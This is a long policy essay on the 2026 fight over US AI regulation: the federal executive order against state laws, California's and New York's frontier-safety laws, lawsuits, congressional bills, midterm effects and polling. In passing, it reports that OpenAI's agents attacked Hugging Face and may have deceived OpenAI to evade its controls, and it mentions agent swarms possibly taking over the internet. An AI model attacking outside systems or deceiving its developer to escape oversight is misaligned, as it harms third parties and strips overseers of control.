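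Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. New York's original bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not. California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether they did could be disputed.

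Compliance should be cheap for companies this large. If the two laws together required twenty full-time staff at $400,000 each, compliance would cost $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all the requirements, and 0.08% for one with $10 billion in revenue. The staffing figure is invented, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the cost to matter to a leading developer. Most of these companies had also promised to publish safety plans before any state required it.

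Lost time matters more in a race, but a week of paperwork a year would barely reduce even a three-month lead.

Fifty similar laws also would not cost a company fifty times as much as one. A company that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours will usually satisfy California too. The Illinois legislature passed a bill that borrows from both states' laws and adds an independent audit of whether a developer follows its own policies, according to the AP report that ABC News ran as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The bill had nearly unanimous support from both parties. Fifty such laws would be a nuisance, but they would endanger the industry only if they started to contradict one another.

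Trump's argument is stronger for laws on how people *use* AI. A small company that sells hiring software in thirty states may face thirty definitions of discrimination without a large legal staff. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power mainly by spreading a technology through their economies, such laws could hurt the United States more than anything California requires of OpenAI. This supports a common rule on hiring software, but it gives no reason to get rid of incident reports from frontier companies.

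### What the December order set in motion

The order has six main parts:

1. The attorney general creates a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list must include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in unconstitutional ways.
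3. Commerce makes the states on that list ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Other agencies consider similar conditions for their own grants.
4. The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that alter truthful outputs.
5. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) starts considering a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
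6. Two White House advisers draft a law for Congress. Their draft must leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

The exemptions in the last step apply only to the proposed law. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers.

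The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January, a day early, but the other agencies were late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that three steps due on 11 March had not happened, and in June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that Commerce had still published neither its list nor the broadband conditions. The missing list held up both the broadband penalty, which applies to the states on it, and the FCC, whose deadline runs from the list's publication.

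The order's threat to withhold broadband money was the part most likely to frighten a governor. Congress had provided $42.45 billion in 2021 to connect homes with poor internet service, and about $21 billion remained after the states had planned their networks. States hoped to spend the remainder on other things, but the order let Commerce withhold it from states with AI laws the administration opposed. In March the agency in charge, NTIA, postponed its guidance on the money, saying it needed time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head promised the guidance for "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September NTIA redirected some of the money to homes and businesses that still had no service, but states would have to wait for the rest of the guidance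 (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for it on 30 September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

A threat to withhold money from states works only if the states that comply receive it. For most of 2026, even a state with no AI law was still waiting for the money, as California was.

The threat did not discourage legislators much. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the AP that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of the Illinois bill, replied to Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Direct pressure on Republicans may have worked better. In February the White House opposed an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator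 in Utah, and it did not become law.

### Why an order cannot displace state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order does so only if it carries out a power that Congress or the Constitution gives the president. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to obey an International Court of Justice ruling on foreign prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court sided with the state because the president could not by himself turn an international obligation into binding domestic law.

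State AI laws therefore remain in force until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). But a federal agency's regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

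The agencies in the order would struggle to show that they have such power. Congress put the FCC in charge of communications such as telephone, radio and cable, and an AI model is none of these. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), an appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up most of its own authority over internet service. The FCC would probably have a weaker case with AI models, because it has never had authority over them.

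The FTC has the better claim, since it has authority over companies that mislead consumers. Its proposed policy statement, issued in July 2026, warned that companies might deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state laws (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). But a policy statement does not bind a court, and a company that tells its customers how it adjusts a model's answers would be hard to accuse of deception. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal with the commission's 1978 attempt to limit sugary food advertisements aimed at children, after which Congress curbed its powers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government would be making itself the arbiter of truth.

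The task force can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution directly. One argument is that states may not regulate business in other states, but the Supreme Court narrowed that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Free speech is a more promising argument against laws like SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies explain how they define categories like hate speech. California could answer that an incident report contains facts about safety and no opinion on a controversial subject. California's position seems stronger, but no appeals court has ruled on it for frontier AI.

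### The lawsuits so far

The Justice Department began with Colorado's law, the only one that Trump's order named. It required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helps decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the suit on 24 April. According to the Justice Department (2026), the law violated the guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unequal results that nobody intended while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. An official added that success in "the AI race" depends on removing barriers.

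Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The state then repealed the law before the FTC criticized it in July, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The administration got what it wanted without a ruling, but it was not solely responsible. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025 because many of them thought it unworkable.

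Minnesota has so far kept its ban on tools that make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds five days before the ban took effect on 1 August, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that the ban would do it irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed and could still win, since the judge did not need to settle the free speech question.

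A ban on fake nude pictures seems unlikely to make the United States lose the race with China. Neither suit concerns the safety of frontier models, and the department's argument in Colorado did not depend on preemption. The order's central legal theory therefore remains largely untested.

Meanwhile, on 15 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the frontier company OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). Federal criminal law is poorly suited to such incidents, so if Bonta wins, state law will have filled one of the larger gaps in federal law.

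### Congress and the moratorium

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI before Trump did. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to broadband funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it used $500 million in new money, equal to 1.2% of the BEAD broadband program, to put conditions on the program's full $42.45 billion. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, disputed that reading. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

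The senators were less united than the vote suggests, since many Republicans who wanted some form of preemption joined the majority once the measure was clearly going to lose. But some Republican senators did oppose the measure because they wanted to protect state laws on children and on musicians' voices, and Republican governors did not want to give up their powers.

House leaders tried again in November with the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They gave up in early December, and a few days later Trump signed his order as a substitute for the law he could not get.

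In March 2026, the White House published its proposed framework for Congress. It asked Congress to override state laws it considered burdensome and to protect children, copyright and free speech. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator, and its proposal would have kept states from regulating AI development. If Congress had followed the framework, it would have removed laws like SB 53 without requiring anything similar in their place.

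Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a more balanced trade on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading companies. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some prominent Republicans also disliked it.

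The draft would suspend the state laws that cost companies least, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which affect a handful of very rich companies. It would presumably leave in place most laws on the use of AI, including the ones that trouble small firms.

In August, Trump complained that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". In his order, he had said that the administration must work with Congress on a national standard. The two statements are consistent only if that standard mostly preempts state laws.

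### Who would hold the power

No comprehensive AI bill has become law. The main proposals differ a good deal in whom they would trust.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (September 2025) | Let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules | The president, through the White House science office |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Require federal testing before the release of an advanced model | An agency, the Energy Department |
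| White House framework (March 2026) | Override many state laws and create no new regulator | Existing agencies, at the states' expense |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Require risk disclosures and audits | Federal agencies and auditors, with states excluded from AI development for three years |
| Shutdown bill (July 2026) | Let the government shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" | An agency, the Department of Homeland Security |
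| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Outlaw superintelligence and its listed precursors, and pause advanced development | Congress, which would set the ban, and a new federal department |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Allow outside evaluation, and let the government block a model in an emergency | The courts, which would have to approve a block |

Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, giving power to an agency largely means giving it to the president, who can dismiss the people in charge. The clearest case is the shutdown bill, which members of both parties introduced after the attack on Hugging Face (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The bill would provide one of the powers that a "strong and smart" president would need and does not clearly have, but a vindictive president could use it to punish a company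 much more effectively than with an export letter.

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, tries to prevent that abuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, having lost 18 days of sales because of a letter from the Commerce Department. But the standard is very demanding. Officials may suspect that a model is dangerous months before they can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and by then somebody may have stolen the model. Safety advocates also objected that evaluators would need no license. The draft would override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

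The superintelligence ban, written by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, leaves officials less discretion than the other bills because Congress would decide in advance what nobody may build. But defining what to ban is difficult, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the listed precursor traits already describe existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement. That would target the development that worries Amodei most, but someone would have to decide how much AI help a human researcher may accept before the work counts as AI improving itself.

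### The case for one national standard

Many people who want strict rules would rather have them from Washington. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 but said it would have preferred a federal law. The federal government has secret intelligence, experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and the power to negotiate with China, all of which California's emergency services office lacks. A model released in Texas can also be used in California, so one state's voters can end up setting policy for the country, or a state that wants the industry's jobs can undercut the rest with looser rules. Frontier AI resembles aviation in this respect, and few people would want each state to set its own standards for airliners.

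A national standard can be a floor, which every state must meet and may exceed, or a ceiling, which no state may exceed. Companies need a ceiling to avoid facing different rules in different states. People who want strict rules can reasonably accept one if it contains real duties, such as outside testing, prompt incident reports and fines large enough to matter to companies. A ceiling without such duties would be worse for them than the current state laws.

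The three-year limit on the freeze in the Obernolte–Trahan draft is meant as reassurance, and it might work for a slow-moving technology. But Amodei's botnet forecast looks only six to twelve months ahead, so if the federal duties turned out to be inadequate, states could not respond in time.

States can also test rules before Congress adopts them. Congress could copy an audit rule that had worked in Illinois and pass over one that had produced only paperwork. This is a reason to delay preemption until there are state rules worth copying, but not indefinitely. The two sides were no closer in December, when an industry representative, a privacy advocate and a Utah lawmaker debated preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

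### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Incomplete counts gave them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats also won most of the governorships at stake, so more states may now pass AI laws. Pending federal bills lapse when the old Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

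Oversight is the most certain to change, because committees need only a majority to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies facing such investigations, expects Democrats to examine chip sales to China, the Pentagon's dealings with AI developers and the independence of the government's testing center. It also expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including their donations to the White House ballroom. Committees could subpoena the audit reports that companies are allowed to keep private under the Accord. Congress would then have information about frontier AI that does not depend on the president.

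Legislation is harder because Senate Democrats have 55 votes and need five Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 12 Republican senators and roughly 30 House Republicans to override him. He can therefore block any strict federal law until January 2029 unless many Republicans vote to override him. But Democrats can also block any bill that only preempts state laws, so Trump can't get the preemption he has wanted since 2025 without giving them something in return.

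That makes a trade possible in which the largest companies accept binding safety duties in exchange for a single national standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, considers a federal standard possible but does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws. Every new state law gives companies more reason to want the trade. Democrats have less reason to hurry, because without a deal the state laws remain in force and more of the governors who sign new ones will be Democrats.

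## How the claim was received in the United States

Trump's best-known allies shared his suspicion of the AI companies' request for rules but did not base their arguments on having a strong and smart president. David Sacks preferred lawsuits, Vice President JD Vance wanted rules that Congress and the White House could agree on, and House Speaker Mike Johnson hoped the companies would restrain themselves. Other Republicans wanted binding limits.

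### Trump's allies

Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, had answered Amodei and Altman the day before the posts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and could agree not to build superintelligence. He opposed an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes. He later told CBS News that the worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

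Liability is a serious alternative to regulation because it doesn't require officials to predict what will go wrong. But it works badly for very large harms, because a company that can't pay hundreds of billions of dollars in damages has too little reason to avoid a disaster on that scale. American courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product. Without an antitrust waiver, each company might have to slow down alone and risk losing customers to the others.

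Vance made his best-known remark moments before Trump published the first of the posts, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*, so it was not a defense of them. He told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) notes that he named no company and did not explain what they hoped to gain. He also said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules so that the rules would last, before Trump wrote that AI needed no control except himself.

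Johnson had made the China argument on CNN the day before, saying that "China will overlap us" if the government regulates AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He wanted solutions but thought Congress should not rush into "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). By 29 September, the day of the Accord, he was hoping for voluntary guardrails, which he expected the companies to offer because "they see the handwriting on the wall" (Political Wire, 2026, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'*). If he meant that the companies saw regulation coming, his explanation is a reason not to rule regulation out, because companies that no longer expected a law would have less reason to volunteer.

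### Divisions among Republicans

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was the most senior Republican to disagree with Trump. On the day of the posts, he said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The next day, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

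Trump's supporters were divided in two ways. Populists such as his former strategist Steve Bannon, who had signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, distrust the technology companies in general. Supporters who wanted AI to advance quickly also disagreed among themselves about security. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described them as splintering over whether national security concerns outweighed the need to stay ahead of China. Sacks warned then that limiting access to the best American models would depart from Trump's strategy for winning the race. The export ban on Anthropic's models was in its last days, so his warning applied to the kind of intervention that Trump would boast about in September.

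Vance seems to have tried to keep both camps happy. In the Salon opinion piece *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) describes Vance's half-skeptical stance as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. That is a critic's guess about Vance's motives, but the polls below suggest that a Republican who wants to be president has reason to avoid Trump's position on AI.

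Democrats found it easier to respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, called Amodei's essay an admission that the country was "driving down a dark, winding road on wet pavement with the headlights off". He said Trump seemed to have "nodded off again", according to the Associated Press. Emanuel spoke on the Saturday, so he was responding to the essay, not the posts. Democratic Senator Chris Coons of Delaware also criticized Trump.

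### Congress before and after the posts

Negotiations over a federal AI law were already in trouble before Trump's posts, so the lack of a law that fall can't simply be blamed on them. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far to go in the bill most likely to pass that year. A few hours before Trump's first post, Basu (2026) called a federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*.

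Later coverage was similar. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. A day later, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote that the window for Congress to act on AI safety before the midterms was "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying.

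The posts may have discouraged some Republicans from backing a bill that Trump might veto. But the posts could hardly have surprised them, since Scribner counted 14 September as the third day in a row that Trump had rejected calls for safety rules. The effect on Congress was therefore probably small, and his opposition over the whole year mattered much more.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment from the Daily Signal, the conservative outlet Mitchell writes for. Thirteen days later, Amodei had dinner with Trump at the White House. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dinner as their first one-on-one meeting. Trump had said beforehand that they would discuss the slowdown, and that he himself favored "Let's go and let's win". Two days after the dinner, Amodei signed the Accord.

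In between, Trump's allies attacked Amodei personally. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who works outside it. The memo links Amodei to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and has ties to AI safety research. According to the memo, the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". A second document, of unclear origin, accuses Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump".

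Some of the ties are real. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to a man who once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety. Both Amodeis reject the label, and Anthropic has been distancing itself from the movement. None of this affects whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, but it may matter to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and buyers could reasonably worry about a company that the president's allies want to make an enemy of.

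OpenAI was in a more comfortable position. According to the AP report on ABC News, Altman had met Trump the week before the posts, on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas, and regularly talks to lawmakers of both parties. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate negotiations. So although Trump named only Amodei, OpenAI was also asking for government involvement.

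Microsoft published a code of conduct for keeping AI under human control on the same Monday, but it can't have written the code in reply to posts that appeared that morning. Curi and Caputo report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were also trying to promote a more positive message about AI's benefits. Both companies sell what the AI build-out needs, so they have a lot to lose if the public turns against it.

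### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The suspicion Vance voiced predates the posts. In an October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules, or a regulator, that suit it. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called this accusation a convenient line for people who want AI to go faster. In August 2026, Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait in line to renew their driver's licenses. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

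Trump wrote that regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Vance suspected that they would secretly benefit from it. These views seem to contradict each other, but both could be right only if they are about different rules. A strict rule could hurt every company, while a weak one written with the leading companies' help could hurt mainly their smaller rivals. Vance's accusation therefore has to be tested separately for each rule.

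| Rule | What a leading company could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A license for every developer | Fewer new competitors | Time, and control over its releases |
| Duties for the largest developers only | Public trust | Money and secrecy, while start-ups pay nothing |
| An agreed slowdown with an antitrust waiver | Lower spending on training | The chance to overtake a rival |
| One federal law in place of state laws | Simpler compliance | Little, if the law is weak |
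| Federal power to block a model | Protection from a reckless rival | The income from a blocked model |

The first row is the classic case of capture. An $8 million annual compliance bill would be trivial for a leading developer but would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. California's SB 53, by contrast, spares start-ups its full duties. Amodei made this point in his October 2025 reply to Sacks, adding that start-ups are among Anthropic's customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company. He also said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on "key areas of AI policy" (Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks’ claims* (2025)).

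His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because Anthropic has more to fear from open-weight models, which are only months behind and often much cheaper, than from start-ups that buy Claude. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could tolerate a rule that made developers responsible for every later use of a model, but a company that gives its model away might find the rule impossible to obey. Such a rule might be justified, given how easily users can remove an open model's safeguards, but it would also be worth a great deal of money to Anthropic and OpenAI.

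Sacks's cartel objection is harder to dismiss than the one about start-ups. If the leading companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, each could postpone expensive training runs and keep charging for its existing models. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan don't remove this worry, because a cartel also needs someone to catch members who break the agreement. A government could reduce the worry by limiting any waiver to safety measures and reviewing the waiver often.

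A draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company that wanted only the benefits should have supported overriding state laws and opposed the rest. Anthropic's leaked draft leans somewhat in that direction, since it would override some state laws but make it very hard to block a model.

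Amodei's broader defense is that he wants less power over AI. "I'm deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", he said on CBS in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025). Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of his sincerity than this statement because the company lost government business over it, although that dispute was about how the military may use Claude and not about slowing down AI.

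Groups without a stake in the AI companies have also called for regulation. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published a letter to the Senate's leaders from a long list of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The groups describe the risks from advanced AI as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", much as Amodei does, but they ask that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They also want independent audits to be mandatory and states to remain free to go further. Some of the signers exist to campaign about AI risk and are not neutral either, but they would gain nothing if regulation protected Anthropic from competitors.

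The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, also fits the accusation badly. Coxon left in September, warning that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A company staging a resignation for commercial reasons would be unlikely to choose that message shortly before selling shares.

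Anthropic's leaders probably believe their warnings and also prefer rules their company can accept. This preference is normal for a business, but it is a reason to be much more skeptical of the details of Anthropic's bills than of its claim that there is a danger, which others can check and many share. The same skepticism should apply to those who call the danger overblown. Huang sells chips to the companies that would slow down, and Sacks has made his career in venture capital.

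### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In a 2026 NBC News Decision Desk poll, 70% of adults were more worried than excited about it, and 69% opposed a data center in their area, including 57% of Republicans. The share who are worried depends a lot on the question. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and let them answer that they were equally concerned and excited. Half were more concerned than excited, 38% were equally both, and 10% were more excited.

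Another poll found that 71% of voters favored candidates who back stricter guardrails on AI. That result is unfavorable to Trump, who says he is the only guardrail AI needs. But a question about one issue can't measure how much voters care about it, and hardly anyone votes on AI alone. The word "guardrails" also sounds positive, and respondents didn't have to choose between safety and something else they wanted.

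Surveys that impose such a choice are more useful for judging Trump's argument:

- Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to win the technology competition with China, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. The rules won by 80% to 9%, with the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.
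- The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, named the race explicitly in mid-2024. Its poll offered a choice between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of each party chose caution.

The second question is slanted because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. The Gallup question is fairer, and its sponsor had no obvious interest in the result, but the question did not mention China. A neutral question would have to include both the risk that caution might let China catch up and the risk that speed might cause a disaster. Both surveys also predate the events of summer 2026.

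In the Gallup survey, nearly four in five people also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of them must have wanted both American leadership and safety rules. Trump's posts treat that combination as impossible, but it makes sense if the rules delay AI development by only a few weeks a year.

### Experiments on the race argument

To test whether hearing about a race changes people's minds, researchers have to give randomly chosen people different messages and compare their answers. A poll can't show this, and very few researchers have run such experiments on AI. The closest is in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018.

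All participants first read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short news articles, which argued that America must stay ahead of China, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that humanity faces the dangers of AI together. Everyone then gave an opinion on investing more in military AI and on cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

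The nationalist article made little difference to either answer. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by about 27%. Respondents also did not see the two policies as opposites. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and 29% agreed with both.

This is weak evidence that the race argument persuades few people who do not already accept it. But the control group had also read that a race was under way, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the race idea itself. The experiment also concerned weapons and cooperation, not safety rules for companies, and took place more than four years before ChatGPT.

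Who made the claim may matter more than the argument for it. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a policy and others that he opposed it. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they were told was his. Trump's posts could therefore have made Republicans more hostile to AI rules even if nobody found "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" convincing. To test this, a pollster would have to ask the same question in the same way before and after 14 September.

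### The golden goose

Trump's economic argument is that limits on AI would kill the "Golden Goose". Sacks had made a similar argument in November 2025, when he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards". He cited a report that AI investment made up about half of economic growth in the first half of that year. Asianet Newsable greatly overstated this as nearly half of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces.

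Estimates of AI's share of growth vary enormously:

| Source | Period | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard economist | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth, counting all computing equipment and software |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | First nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" |

The main reason for the difference is imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP, although installing the server and building a hall for it do. Furman and the St. Louis Fed counted the investment, while Hatzius also accounted for the imports. Furman warned that his figure did not mean growth would have been zero without AI, since lower interest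 rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries.

Another weakness of the goose comparison is that investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. Suppose companies spend $400 billion on AI one year and $500 billion the next. In a $30 trillion economy, the extra $100 billion adds about a third of a percentage point to growth, or half that if half of it goes to imports. If they spend $500 billion again in the third year, they add nothing more to growth, even without regulation. So AI's boost to growth would fade as soon as spending leveled off, unless the finished data centers made the rest of the economy more productive.

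Trump's argument is a reasonable objection to a long halt in AI development, which would leave companies with half-built data centers and large debts. It is a weak objection to audits or incident reports, because companies could keep building and selling at full speed while evaluators worked inside them. Even if new models came more slowly, construction might not fall much, because companies also need data centers to run the models they already sell.

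Opposition to data centers is a more immediate threat to the build-out than safety rules are. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local campaigns, counted $98 billion in projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. The opponents have ordinary reasons, though Trump blames a conspiracy. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs to demand from data centers. Customers pay those costs in their bills, and a finished data center employs few people. According to the Associated Press, voters also worry that AI will take jobs and undermine children's education.

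These complaints are mostly not about rogue AI, so audits of frontier models would not satisfy a town that is angry about its electricity bills. The complaints still make the politics harder for Trump, because his strategy for winning the race needs thousands of local approvals that a president can't order. Some people who distrust the industry as a whole might object less to a data center if they thought somebody was supervising its owner.

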